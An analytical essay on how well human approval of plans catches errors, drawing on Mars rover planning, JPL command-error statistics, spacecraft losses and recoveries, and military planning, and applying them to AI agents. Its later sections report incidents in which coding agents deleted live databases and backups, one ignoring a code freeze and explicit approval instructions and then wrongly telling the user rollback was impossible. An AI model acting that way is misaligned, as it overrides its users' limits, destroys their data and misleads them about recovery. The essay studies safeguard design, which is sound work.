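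*Planning Mars Memory* (Linde, 2004), an observational study of the rover teams, quotes an objection of this sort from a Spirit meeting on 10 March 2004. The team was thinking of aiming an infrared instrument at some rocks. One scientist reminded the others that the rover had once driven away from a trench, tried to aim back at it and missed wildly, because its estimate of its own position was wrong. The scientist warned that the same thing could happen again because of the ground in front of the rover.

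This reply is a good defense of the meeting, but it credits some of the success to someone other than the plan's builder. The scientist knew about the trench from an earlier sol, and that knowledge would have been just as useful to a reviewer who had no hand in the new plan. If specialists caught what the builder missed, approval worked because the people in the meeting knew different things. The builder contributed by being able to explain to them why the plan was as it was.

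There is some evidence that building a plan is a good way to find its faults. In *My first day roving on Mars*, the scientists consulted the rover drivers about the target and approved it before anyone noticed the trouble with the battery or the small rock on the route. Those problems turned up only when the planners worked out the whole sol and the drivers constructed the drive. This was a single shift, and the scientists had approved a goal rather than a detailed plan, but constructing the drive did force somebody to think about every metre of it.

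The same shift ended with a final walk-through, in which the trainee heard people around the room call "check!" as each confirmed that the plan represented their own part correctly. This is a good way to find parts that were lost or altered in the merging, but a worse way to find mistakes people had already made in their own parts. The trainee also helped double-check the plan for typing errors and broken constraints. Barrett and colleagues concede that so much manual work created many opportunities for error, though they think it also gave the team several ways to recover.

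### How planners learned to judge a plan

Scientists practised operating the rovers in field tests before the landings. Linde reports that they began by planning one sol at a time and became skilled at plans that branched over several sols or even weeks. Some senior members had worked on the earlier Mars missions Viking and Pathfinder, and many of the younger ones were graduate students of the mission's scientists, so a lot of teaching happened on the job. Linde still asked whether there had been enough time for this teaching at every level.

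Much of what the team learned was how far to trust its software. The scientists' planning tool gave rough estimates of available power, and the team found over time that it could plan to use well over 100 per cent of the estimate. Distances were also unreliable: Spirit's wheels measured 637 metres of travel in the first ninety sols, but the team's own reckoning of the rover's positions gave 506. A newcomer with the same screens but without this experience would have rejected some good plans and trusted some inaccurate pointing.

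Later recruits learned by shadowing. The 2013 trainee read the training documents, found them insufficient, and then sat beside working tactical planners through whole shifts. By then the job also included integrating the command sequences, so one person could follow the plan from the scientists' goals to the commands. *Learning to Drive the Mars Rovers*, an account on JPL's robotics site, mentions that recruiters looking for drivers favoured people who had already worked on the mission and were likely to know the rover's subsystems.

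The mission team even scheduled its staff by hand. Each shift needed people for six engineering positions. Although software exists for that kind of scheduling problem, Barrett and colleagues say the team worked out the schedule in a spreadsheet every two months because doing so showed them which positions were short of trainees.

Training of this kind makes it hard to separate the advantage of having helped build a plan from the advantage of general experience. A tactical planner who had built that day's plan had normally built many others, or watched them being built, and might have judged a plan made by others nearly as well. Testing this would have meant giving experienced planners a plan they had never seen, which the missions had no reason to do on a working day.

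The Curiosity team had to keep producing experienced planners, but thin staffing and shorter planning shifts made it hard to teach people in the traditional way, at the console during live operations. *Practical Operational Readiness Gambits* (Bean, Gajeway et al., 2021) describes a separate training venue the team set up, where trainees carry out shadow operations in parallel with the real shift and cannot affect it.

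## The case that approval worked because plans were few, slow and familiar

Experience made the rover planners better judges, and their working conditions may have helped just as much. The teams made few plans, spent hours on each, and had run most of the activities before. Reviewers could therefore give much more attention to anything unusual in a plan than someone answering a stream of unfamiliar requests from an agent can.

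The best figures on this come from JPL engineers who studied the mistakes teams make when commanding spacecraft. The figures cover how many files a team sends and how familiar its work is. Accounts of Curiosity's planning are more useful for judging pace.

### What JPL counts as an error

A command file is a package of instructions that a team sends to a spacecraft. *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) gives JPL's definition of a command file error: a mistake in the file, a mistake in developing or delivering it, or the omission of a file that the team should have sent. JPL counts these errors even when they are harmless. On the web page *Command Errors*, a message counts as an error only if the spacecraft rejects it, goes into a fault condition, suffers some harm or doesn't do what the team intended. JPL's count also includes some errors that nobody could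 find by reading the file, because the file was correct and somebody sent it wrongly or not at all.

For *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations*, JPL staff reviewed 1,580 incident reports from the Voyager and Magellan missions, dated 1977 to 1991, and classed 38 per cent of the errors as human.

Meshkat's *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors* describes how to estimate the number of errors a team should expect in a given month, so that managers can tell whether a bad month was just bad luck. The data were flight projects' monthly totals of files sent, commands and blocks of commands in those files, products the flight team turned out, and errors. Each month was also rated for novelty, meaning how unfamiliar the operations were to the team running them. According to NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process*, novelty is high in the first few months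 of a mission and during unusual operations, such as hitting a comet.

Meshkat's spreadsheet, the Sigma Tool, treats each of the *n* files a team sends in a month as having the same chance *p* of an error. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of sixes in *n* throws of a die. The expected number is *np*, and the standard deviation, the usual spread around it, is the square root of *np*(1 − *p*). The user enters the number of files and marks the month as high or low in novelty, and high novelty raises *p* by half. The tool then plots the actual errors against the expected number and against lines one, two and three standard deviations above it.

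The chart for one sample project shows no more errors just after launch than the team should have expected. During novel operations, the team should have expected about one every two months. Meshkat warns that the team may not deserve all the credit for a recent long stretch without errors, since it was sending few commands and repeating many of them.

### How much files and novelty explain

Meshkat first measured the correlation between each monthly figure and the number of errors, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.57 for the number of files, 0.53 for novelty, 0.31 for commands, 0.30 for blocks and 0.22 for the team's output of products.

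Files and novelty also had a correlation of 0.58 with each other, presumably because teams send a lot of files when they are doing something new. That makes it hard to separate their effects. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in errors that a straight line can account for, which is about 33 per cent for files alone and 28 per cent for novelty alone. These can't simply be added, because they overlap. The standard formula for two overlapping variables gives

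(0.57² + 0.53² − 2 × 0.57 × 0.53 × 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58²) ≈ 0.39

when worked with unrounded figures. Once the number of files is known, novelty explains only about another six per cent of the variation.

Meshkat fitted a more flexible, quadratic formula and got a similar result. Files and novelty together explained about 40 per cent of the variation in errors, and all the variables explained about 50 per cent. Meshkat points out that a smooth formula can't fully capture errors, because they come in whole numbers and happen partly by chance. Errors are so rare that chance alone changes the monthly count a good deal, so 40 per cent is respectable.

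The novelty figure deserves more suspicion than the file count. The team added it only after trying other things, such as shifting the activity figures in time, so it had already seen the errors when it chose this variable. Someone also has to decide which months were novel, and a month with many errors can look more novel in hindsight. Meshkat describes a test of whether the binomial model fits the data but reports no result.

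These figures have a bigger problem as evidence that reviewers do better when they have less to review. In the binomial model, more files bring more errors only because there are more chances for one, so a file has the same chance of an error in a month of ten files as in an equally novel month of a hundred. If busy people checked each file less carefully, the chance per file would rise with the number of files, but the Sigma Tool does not include such an effect. The variable closest to how busy the team was, its output of products, had the weakest link with errors. The figures are therefore good evidence that a team that sends less will make fewer errors in total, but poor evidence that it will check each file better. However, people's catch rate (the share of faulty plans or actions they stop) does fall over long sessions with agents.

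### A month of sixty files

Meshkat also built a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each item depends on the items that feed into it. For one project, the network's probability of a command error was 0.78 per cent in cruise (the quiet stretch of flight between planets), 1.84 per cent in early phases or critical events, and 1.65 per cent on average. The slides don't specify whether these probabilities are per file, per command or something else. The following example assumes they are per file and that the team sends an invented total of 60 files a month.

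In cruise, the expected number of errors across 60 files is 60 × 0.0078, or 0.47. The chance that all 60 are free of errors is 0.9922⁶⁰, or about 63 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 37 per cent.

| Phase | Chance of an error per file | Expected errors in 60 files | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.78% | 0.47 | 0.68 | 37% |
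| Average | 1.65% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 63% |
| Early phase or critical event | 1.84% | 1.10 | 1.04 | 67% |

If the team makes three errors in a month of cruise, that is more than three standard deviations above the expected number, and a manager should look for a cause. Three errors in a month with a critical event are within two standard deviations of the expected number and may well be bad luck. The team would have to send about 142 files in cruise to expect as many errors as in the critical month.

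The two models differ on how much novelty matters. Under the Sigma Tool's rule, a cruise rate of 0.78 per cent would rise by half, to 1.17 per cent, with 0.70 expected errors and a 51 per cent chance of at least one. The network's rate for critical events is more than double its cruise rate. Critical events may differ from cruise in more than novelty, though, and in the network much of the difference comes from the work being harder. The probability of high operational complexity is 65 per cent in critical phases and 35 per cent in cruise, while the probability that operators have low skill stays at 7 per cent throughout.

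Other causes had nearly as strong an effect as workload in the network. Cooperative rather than adversarial management lowered the probability of an error by about 0.4 percentage points in quiet periods. A cooperatively managed team in a busy period was only about 0.1 points more likely to make an error than an adversarially managed one in a quiet period. These figures depend on what the model's builders put in, but there is some evidence from real missions that organisation matters. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) reports that command errors fell on later JPL missions after a review of four spacecraft led to nine recommendations. The two most important were to give each command a unique, clear identifier and to train flight teams regularly in command procedures. Neither requires a team to send fewer files or stick to familiar work.

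### Errors that got through

All these figures count errors that got past the reviewers. They leave out the faults that somebody caught in a walkthrough and fixed before uplink, and those faults would show whether approval worked.

The difference matters because two different teams can have the same error rate. If a share *f* of files has a fault when it reaches the reviewers, and the reviewers catch a share *c* of the faults, the share that gets through is *f* × (1 − *c*). The cruise rate of 0.78 per cent could come from a team that puts faults in 10 per cent of its files and catches 92 per cent of the faults, or from one that puts faults in 1 per cent and catches only 22 per cent.

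The rise from 0.78 to 1.84 per cent is ambiguous in the same way. In the first of these teams, unfamiliar work might have lowered the reviewers' catch rate from 92 to 82 per cent. Or the catch rate might have stayed the same while the writers made faults in 24 per cent of files instead of 10. Only the first explanation would support the idea that familiarity made *approval* work. Under the second, familiar work is safer mainly because its writers make fewer faults.

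The network puts the probability of an operator mistake at about 11 per cent in cruise and 26 per cent in critical phases. In every phase, the probability of a command error is 7 per cent of the probability of a mistake. This is weak evidence that reviewers caught the other mistakes, because the constant ratio suggests that the modellers fixed it beforehand, and nothing in the slides ties it to review.

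### How slow the work was

Mission planning was slow in the sense that each plan took hours. The first rover teams had a 19.5-hour cycle, and Curiosity's daily planning began as two shifts of about eight hours each. Gaines and colleagues report that this fell to a single shift of 10 hours, and then 9.5, as the team gained experience and better tools. For Perseverance, JPL aimed for five hours.

Those hours were full, though. Curiosity's daily team had six meetings before uplink, from an early one on the rover's health to a last one that approved the commands, and people wrote and tested sequences between meetings. In one of the later meetings, the team read through together only the sequences that control the day as a whole and its main blocks, and the rover drivers' sequences. Scientists told Gaines and colleagues that they sometimes didn't have time to analyse new data and respond to it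 before the rover drove away. MAPGEN's developers had said that the tactical planners on the earlier rovers also worked under time pressure. If the team ran late, it could miss the rover's morning communication window, and the new plan would not go up that day.

The word "slow" fits orbiters better than rovers. According to Lakdawalla's *Mars Operations*, navigators set an orbiter's path so far ahead that scientists can plan observations months in advance, while a rover team has to wait for each day's data. Rover teams still approved plans successfully, so slack in the schedule can't have been essential. They may have needed enough hours to do the checks, though, and a user who glances at an agent's plan for thirty seconds doesn't spend enough time to check it.

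The teams also chose to give up some speed. Working on Mars time was such a strain that the Curiosity team and the earlier rover teams switched to Earth daytime hours after about the first three months. When the rover's data arrived late in the Earth day, the team planned the next morning. By then the rover was already awake without new commands, and it could not get a new plan until the following Martian morning.

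The sol in between is a restricted sol. The team has to plan it in advance and avoids anything that would make the latest data useless. For instance, the team would not normally let the rover drive, because the next planning shift would then have no pictures of where it had ended up. Restricted sols made up 41 per cent of Curiosity's mission when Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017) counted them in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*.

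Weekends and holidays had a similar effect, because the team wrote a single plan for two or three sols. The rover's computer was in use for an average of 611 minutes a sol under one-sol plans, 537 under two-sol plans (12 per cent less) and 519 under three-sol plans (15 per cent less). The 2017 paper attributes the drop to the limited capacity of a planning shift to develop and validate commands. That is probably only part of the reason, since the team also had less to ask for after a drive, when it had no pictures for choosing targets.

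The same averages show that reviewers could take on more when they had to. A three-sol plan contained about 1,560 minutes of computer time, two and a half times as much as a single-sol plan, and the team approved it in one shift. Some of this was undemanding, such as background weather measurements. But a senior planner told Gaines and colleagues that the extra activity in these shifts made training harder, because people needed more experience to manage it. The study didn't record whether more errors got through.

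### Making plans small enough to check

A team with fixed hours that must check everything it sends can keep the job manageable by asking the rover to do less. The Curiosity case study by Gaines and colleagues has good evidence that the team did this. It covered three campaigns totaling 67 sols and included interviews with thirteen scientists, rover drivers and lead planners.

Before building the day's plan, the team judged how complicated the proposed activities would be to develop and validate. According to Gaines and colleagues, they did this because taking on too much could mean missing the uplink, and overloading people could lead to mistakes. The judgement was difficult, and the right answer kept changing because an activity takes much less attention after several repetitions than it does the first time. The team wrote complexity guidelines from experience, but interviewees said these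 did not account for how experienced that day's staff were or how awkward the terrain was.

The team also deliberately made some of its work familiar by keeping templates and reusable sequences that had already run on Mars or been through an earlier review. This left less to write and check on the day. Interviewees liked the time this saved but thought relying on a fixed set might limit what the team could do.

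Checking plans against the flight rules took up much of the team's capacity. People still had to check many rules by hand, and the software reported many violations that were false or that the team had intended. Somebody had to deal with and document each one, and the interviewees complained about the time this took. A person who clears a long list of false alarms every day may also become quick to dismiss a real one, so familiarity could have made review worse here.

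In October 2014, a comet called Siding Spring passed close to Mars while Curiosity was surveying an outcrop named Pahrump Hills. During a planning shift, the team discovered that the high-priority comet observations unexpectedly interfered with the survey. It postponed the survey work, and three of the campaign's 19 sols included none. In two of the three campaigns, the team also left a few sols almost empty because the shift was too short to fill every sol of a longer plan.

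Gaines and colleagues estimated how much more work the rover could have done in each campaign with its leftover energy and computer time.

| Campaign | Sols | Unused capacity | Per sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pahrump Hills | 19 | 72 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Artist's Drive | 24 | 62 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Marias Pass | 24 | 70 hours | 2.9 hours |

The rover's computer was in use for about ten hours on an ordinary sol, so this is a lot of lost science. Review accounts for only some of it. Several interviewees considered producing and validating commands a main reason the rover had spare capacity, but the study found that the biggest obstacle was that people needed to see new data before deciding what to do next. Engineers also overestimated how much power activities would use, and the team set aside time for overruns that usually didn't happen.

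By the time of the study, experienced staff dropped many ideas as too complicated before anyone wrote them down. Those ideas never reached the approval meeting and the researchers could not count them, so the approval record looks better than the reviewers alone could have made it. When a user asks an agent for complicated work, there is no such filter unless somebody adds one.

Some Curiosity staff suggested letting the rover add activities by itself whenever it had time and energy left. This would yield more science, but nobody on Earth would have approved the timing of the added activities. One lead planner remarked that the more people trust the rover to act on its own, the less data they need before planning.

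## The case that other safeguards caught what reviewers missed

Reviewers don't have to catch every mistake if something else can deal with the ones they miss. Perhaps teams approved faulty commands fairly often, and missions survived because a simulation exposed the fault before uplink, the spacecraft protected itself, or people had time to fix the problem afterwards. If so, an agent's user who copied only the approval meeting would be leaving out the more important safeguards.

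*Human Error and the International Space Station* comes close to arguing that other safeguards caught what reviewers missed. Harris and Simpson, who both worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which runs science operations on the station, assume that no amount of effort will stop operators making mistakes. They conclude that designers should make mistakes quick to spot and possible to recover from. But they see this as a backstop and call prevention the first and most effective line of defence, so they aren't claiming that checking beforehand did little.

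Fault protection is onboard software that detects trouble without human help and puts the spacecraft in a state meant to be safe until somebody responds. In January 2020 it switched off the science instruments on Voyager 2, a probe launched in 1977. By early March the spacecraft was working normally again, according to JPL's *Voyager 2 Returns to Normal Operations* (2020). But the state is only as safe as its designers made it, and on Mars Global Surveyor it led to the loss of the spacecraft.

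### The loss of Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor left Earth in 1996 and studied Mars from orbit for longer than any spacecraft before it. It had just begun its fourth extended mission when it went silent in November 2006. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of a NASA internal review board, traces the loss to a discrepancy that was too small to matter on its own.

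The spacecraft had two redundant control systems, each with its own copy of settings that should have matched. One setting controlled where the main antenna pointed in contingency mode, the state the spacecraft entered after a fault. In September 2005 the operations team updated this setting on the two systems at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but the team found it when they later read out the whole memory, and they set out to correct it.

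The team sent the correction in June 2006 as a direct memory command, which writes a value to a numbered location in the computer's memory. The team had specified the wrong addresses, so the command damaged two settings. The first limited how far the solar arrays could turn, and it stopped working. The second was the antenna direction for contingency mode, which the team had been trying to correct.

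Nothing happened for five months, presumably because the arrays never went past their limits and no fault put the spacecraft into contingency mode. On 2 November, the team sent a routine command to turn the arrays away from the sun to control the temperature. Because the limits were gone, one array drove against its mechanical stop. Fault protection classed the array's drive as stuck, switched to the backup controller and put the spacecraft into contingency mode.

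In that mode the spacecraft turned so that the sun shone directly on one of its two batteries. The battery overheated, and the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut the charging short on every orbit. The other battery could not carry the full load alone, and both were probably flat within twelve hours.

The ground team had little chance of working this out. During a scheduled 13-minute contact on 2 November, it saw numerous alarms, but the data also indicated that the array was turning freely on the backup hardware, and nothing suggested immediate danger. The team called in the engineers it needed. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers picked up nothing, because the second damaged setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth. Some radio science equipment on a separate schedule had recorded a faint signal from the spacecraft within hours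 of the first alarms, but staff only discovered the recording the following week. NASA ended its recovery efforts in January 2007.

The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. JPL announced that the board was preparing recommendations for other missions, including more thorough reviews of all non-routine changes to stored data before upload.

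Review failed in June rather than November, because the November command was right for the spacecraft the team thought it had. A reviewer could have studied that command closely without finding an error. LADEE's rule checker had the same weakness, since it depended on an operator entering the correct starting state. Anyone who approves a plan also accepts a description of the machine that will carry it out, and errors in that description are hard to see from the plan.

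The June command was also an unusual operation, but the mission was old and familiar, so Meshkat's monthly novelty rating for June 2006 would probably have been low. The board noted that NASA had cut the mission's staff and budget over its extensions. It found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk, and criticised the mission for not assessing the risks of normal staff turnover.

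This case is evidence both for and against the idea that other safeguards caught what reviewers missed. Reviewers let a serious error through, but fault protection then turned a jammed solar array into a lost spacecraft, somewhat as the safety limit on NEAR's engine had started that spacecraft tumbling. The redundant control systems had created the need for the correction. One bad command had damaged both the array limits, a normal protection, and the antenna direction, the fallback for when protections fail. If the antenna had pointed at Earth, the team might have seen the battery overheating and had some hours to act.

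A full memory readout had exposed the harmless mismatch. Another one after the June correction, compared with what the team had meant to write, would presumably have exposed the harmful error. The team had five months to make this easy check, but nobody seems to have done it.

NASA's collection of lessons learned includes a mission whose team uploaded new flight software without a patch that fixed a defective countdown timer. The project had planned an independent watchdog timer, which stops an operation that runs too long, but never built it because resources were short. The thrusters kept firing past the intended shutdown time, which ended the mission. This is probably the clearest case for the safeguards view, because reviewers missed the omission and the watchdog timer would have made it harmless.

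### The recovery of Voyager 2

On 21 July 2023, flight controllers sent Voyager 2 a series of planned commands that turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) explains that the spacecraft, more than 12 billion miles away, could then neither receive commands nor send back data.

Reviewers had caught the mistake. The Voyager 2 team had built a command to make a fine adjustment to the antenna's pointing, then realised that it had the wrong parameters. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, says in Cosmos' *How did NASA lose and recover Voyager 2?* (2023) that the team rebuilt the command correctly but then "accidentally sent the earlier version". The error came in between approval and uplink.

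JPL's 2002 review of command errors recommended unique command identifiers, which might have prevented the mix-up. That depends on how the Voyager team had labelled its two versions, which Dodd doesn't describe.

JPL had programmed Voyager 2 to reset its orientation several times a year, using the Sun and the star Canopus as guides. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the error, and Dodd was confident that it would restore contact but didn't want to rely on it. A large dish at NASA's deep-space station near Canberra, the only one of the three stations that still has a line of sight to the spacecraft, began listening for a signal. Dunn (2023), in *NASA listens for Voyager 2 spacecraft after wrong command cuts contact*, reported that people considered this unlikely to work, but by 1 August the station had detected a signal too faint to carry data. It then transmitted a single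 instruction, at well above its normal strength, for the spacecraft to turn its antenna back to Earth. The command and the reply each took 18.5 hours to arrive. Voyager 2 was sending data again on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake.

Bad commands had pointed both spacecraft's antennas away from Earth, but the two had very different amounts of time to recover. Mars Global Surveyor had about twelve hours because its position was draining its batteries. Voyager 2 draws its power from plutonium, so it could point slightly the wrong way for months. The Voyager team had arguably done better at review, since it had found its error beforehand, but that made no difference once the wrong version had been sent. Voyager 2 recovered because its automatic reset worked independently of the latest commands and the spacecraft had enough power to wait for it.

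### Counting failures without counting catches

These are two well-known cases, and a fuller record might show how typical they are. The best candidate is JPL's set of 1,580 incident reports from the two Voyager spacecraft and the Venus probe Magellan. JPL staff attributed 38 per cent of the reports to human error, or about 600 errors if each report counts as one. All three spacecraft were still flying when the reports ended in 1991.

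*Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* does not report how many of the errors reached a spacecraft, or how many would have done harm if nobody had stepped in, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds that missions can absorb a great many mistakes. It sorted the 204 Magellan reports that involved human error into clusters to find out how the errors were related, as part of a programme to prevent them.

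JPL responded to its errors mostly by adding prevention. NASA names Mars Global Surveyor among the four missions whose command errors prompted the 2002 review, yet the spacecraft received its fatal command about four years later. The review's recommendations evidently reduced errors without eliminating them, as Harris and Simpson would expect.

Incident reports, like the command-error rates, leave out whatever reviewers caught before uplink, so they can make approval seem to have failed more often than it did. An invented example, this time including later safeguards, shows how large the distortion can be. Over many years, a team writes 1,000 faulty files, each of which would do lasting harm if nothing stopped it. Reviewers catch 92 per cent of them, or 920, and later safeguards deal with 95 per cent of the 80 that reach the spacecraft, or 76. The remaining four do lasting harm.

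The incident reports would list only the 80 that reviewers missed. A reader would see the safeguards succeed 76 times and the reviewers fail 80 times, but wouldn't see the 920 that reviewers caught. So the reports can't show whether reviewers or safeguards caught more.

The objection is right, and it weakens any claim that approval contributed little. The Voyager team's catch is on record only because the team then sent the wrong version. We know about the rover drivers' mistyped arm speed because they described it in a paper. There must have been many more such catches. The arm-speed error also shows how hard it is to divide the credit between the simulator and the drivers, who noticed the error by watching a simulated arm move too slowly. The simulator was no use without a person who knew how fast the arm should go, and that person would probably have missed the number on a page.

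Mission losses are good evidence of how reviewers fail, though they are poor evidence of how often, because successful catches are missing from the record. The Mars Global Surveyor board found that the procedures could not have caught the error even if followed properly, and it did not blame an inattentive reviewer. The procedures would have had this flaw no matter how many other kinds of errors reviewers had caught.

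The example also shows why it matters that the two defences fail separately.

| Arrangement | Faults that do lasting harm, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Reviewers only | 80 |
| Later safeguards only | 50 |
| Both, failing independently | 4 |
| Both, if a quarter of the faults that reviewers miss also disable the safeguards | 23 |

In the last row, 20 of the 80 missed faults get through because the safeguards are already broken, and the safeguards miss three of the other 60. That makes 23 failures, almost six times the four there would be if the two defences were independent. Mars Global Surveyor's June command belongs with the 20 faults that broken safeguards let through.

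### Copies, backups and undo

Agents that work on computers can also have safeguards. A sandbox lets a program run without affecting anything outside it, and a staging copy duplicates a live system so that people can test changes before making them for real. Both do roughly what simulation did for the rover teams, with the advantage that a copied database includes every odd record in the original, while simulated Mars contains only the rocks that someone has put there. Backups and undo functions allow time to recover from a mistake, as Voyager 2 had.

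Limits on what an agent's account can access also act as a kind of fault protection. They matter a good deal because an agent can do damage in a few seconds, before anyone watching the screen can step in, so either a limit stops the action or people repair the damage later.

A case from July 2025 shows several of these safeguards working or failing. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose customers build and run software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

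The freeze did not prevent the deletion because the agent could still reach the live database, and the only safeguard was text telling it not to run destructive commands. On a rover mission, somebody would have inspected the command before uplink, and a flight rule might have blocked it.

Afterwards the agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be rolled back. LatestLY reproduces the post in which he reported that the rollback had worked. It probably worked because of a feature that Replit had introduced about two months earlier. Soto (2025) describes the feature in *Replit App History*, written for Neon, the company that supplied the database technology. At each checkpoint, such as the completion of a new feature, Replit saved the state of the database along with the code. Neon could keep these versions efficiently because it stores changes separately instead of overwriting old data,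 and it typically kept the history for up to seven days. This is a supplier's description of its own product, but Lemkin's recovery suggests that it was broadly accurate.

The data survived because the deletion left a record of them untouched. Recovering them also required someone to try the rollback after the agent had said it was impossible. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement from the start. Mars Global Surveyor's controllers had a similar problem when the spacecraft's data gave no sign of immediate danger. In both cases, the machine that had gone wrong was also the main source of information about the damage. Harris and Simpson cite a standard method for estimating human error that lists the lack of an obvious way to reverse an action among the conditions that make errors more likely. Replit's customers could reverse the deletion, but this was not obvious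 to Lemkin after what the agent had told him.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, had improved its rollback systems, and was working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The planning mode is a kind of plan approval, and by itself it would have helped least here, because Lemkin's agent already had instructions to wait for approval and ignored them. Separating the databases would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent's instructions were.

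According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change a development database but can only read the live one, through a copy. When a customer publishes a new version, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one. The software flags changes that could remove data, lets the customer test the new version on a temporary copy of the live system, and applies the changes once the customer approves.

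A person's approval still decides whether some data survive. If a customer renames a column and does not confirm it when prompted, the column's data are lost. That approval now comes at one point, after a trial on realistic data, and covers a short list of risky changes that software has flagged. This is closer to how the rover teams worked than a stream of permission prompts would be.

Replit's rollback feature has gaps too. Restoring an earlier version of a project leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring the live database is a separate procedure. A customer who assumed that rollback covered everything could restore the code and leave the data damaged.

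### Safeguards the agent can reach

Lemkin was fortunate that the agent had not deleted the history along with the database. In April 2026 a coding agent came much closer to deleting both at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the live database and all the backups of its storage volume with one request, in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

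Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explains that the agent found an access token (a stored key that lets programs use an account) on the disk and sent the deletion straight to Railway's programming interface. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website. The programming interface deleted at once, with no undo, because Railway had built it for automated scripts. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

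The company had backups and its host had an undo function, but a single request removed the backups and bypassed the undo function. An error in the June 2006 memory command likewise damaged both the system and its fallback. The number of safeguards is a poor measure of protection unless we also know which of them a single mistake could disable at once.

A staging copy can fail in the same way. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which a user told a coding agent to change only a test copy of a project, and the agent deleted about 48,000 of the real files in 103 seconds. The reported cause was a directory junction in the copy, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another. The agent misread where the copy ended and the real project began.

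Cross also reports a case that ended better. On 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes while Anthropic's Claude was doing a routine page renumbering. He got them back only because the file-storage service Dropbox had kept old versions. This ordinary feature of a consumer product worked better than PocketOS's backups because the agent could not reach the old versions.

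The time limit on recovery matters as much as the location of the backup. Replit's seven days and Railway's 48 hours are enough when a database vanishes and customers complain within the hour. They don't help with an error like the one on Mars Global Surveyor, which had no visible effect for five months. Suppose the agent moving the charity's donor records drops the pence from every gift. The totals look nearly right, and nobody notices until the director prepares the annual accounts. By then every recent backup contains the same mistake, and restoring an older one would discard months of new donations. She could still rebuild the records from the old database if she had insisted on keeping it long enough.

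### Actions that cannot be undone

Backups can't undo some of an agent's actions, because the effects are outside the system that was backed up. If the charity's agent emails the wrong figures to 3,000 donors, the director can send an apology, but the donors will have read the first message. A payment is a little easier to reverse, since banks and recipients sometimes agree to return the money. The damage from leaked data may depend on what leaked. The charity can replace an exposed password in minutes and make the old one useless, but it can't change donors' home addresses.

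Some spacecraft actions were irreversible too. A thruster that fires too long burns fuel that can't be replaced, which is why the missing watchdog timer did so much damage. But teams had a known list of these actions and gave them special attention. An open-ended agent may do something irreversible during ordinary work, and the command that publishes a file to the open web can look very much like the one that saves it to a private folder.

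Even deletion can become irreversible when other safeguards are poor. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season, months of work, from a production server, and the show could not air. If the server had kept a protected version history, restoring the season would have taken an afternoon.

That makes reversibility partly a matter of design, and a delay is often enough to provide it. Railway's 48-hour delay turned a permanent deletion into a temporary one, and delays also work for some actions that affect people or systems outside the organization. An email program can hold outgoing messages for an hour, and a bank can hold a payment until the next day. A sandbox with no internet connection prevents messages, payments and leaks altogether, but it would also stop the charity's agent from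 switching the website over, which is part of its job.

These safeguards change what a user needs to approve. The director can let the agent create the new database and copy the records without checking closely, as long as the agent cannot change or delete the old ones. It is more useful for her to check the email to donors and the eventual deletion of the old copy. Delaying the email by an hour would give her time to stop it, but the delay helps only if she opens one of the messages before they go out and compares the figure with the donor's record.

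## Approval in military planning

A missile strike, like the charity's email to 3,000 donors, can't be taken back. Backups and undo functions are little help in war, so a commander's approval has to prevent more of the harm than approval did on a rover mission. Military planning also meets the four conditions less fully. Staff officers are experts and have written limits, but many of these limits need interpreting. The officers may have months to plan or only hours. Their domain isn't closed, because an enemy can do things that nobody has listed.

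### From a mission to an approved plan

Joint planning involves more than one of the armed services. The US process has seven steps. In the first two, planning initiation and mission analysis, the staff works out what higher authority wants and what forces, time and limits it has. According to The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial reprint of the doctrine, the staff develops the concept of the operation in the next four steps and turns it into a plan or an order in the last.

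The staff first drafts several courses of action, which are different ways of carrying out the mission. Each specifies which forces go where, in what order and to do what. Under the doctrine, each must be adequate (it would accomplish the mission), feasible (the forces, time and transport exist), acceptable (the gain is worth the expected losses and risk), complete, and clearly different from the others.

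Next the staff wargames each option. Officers running the friendly side describe a move, an officer playing the enemy answers it, and the friendly side responds. This exposes gaps, such as a unit that would run out of fuel before its supplies arrived, and the staff amends the option to fix them. The staff then scores each option against criteria such as speed or expected losses, and recommends one. The commander can accept the recommendation, change it, combine parts of several options, choose another or send the staff back to start again.

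The Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* has about 38 pages on mission analysis and on drafting, wargaming and comparing options before it reaches approval. By the time a plan is ready for approval, the commander has usually given guidance and heard the staff's analysis, and knows a good deal about the plan without having written it.

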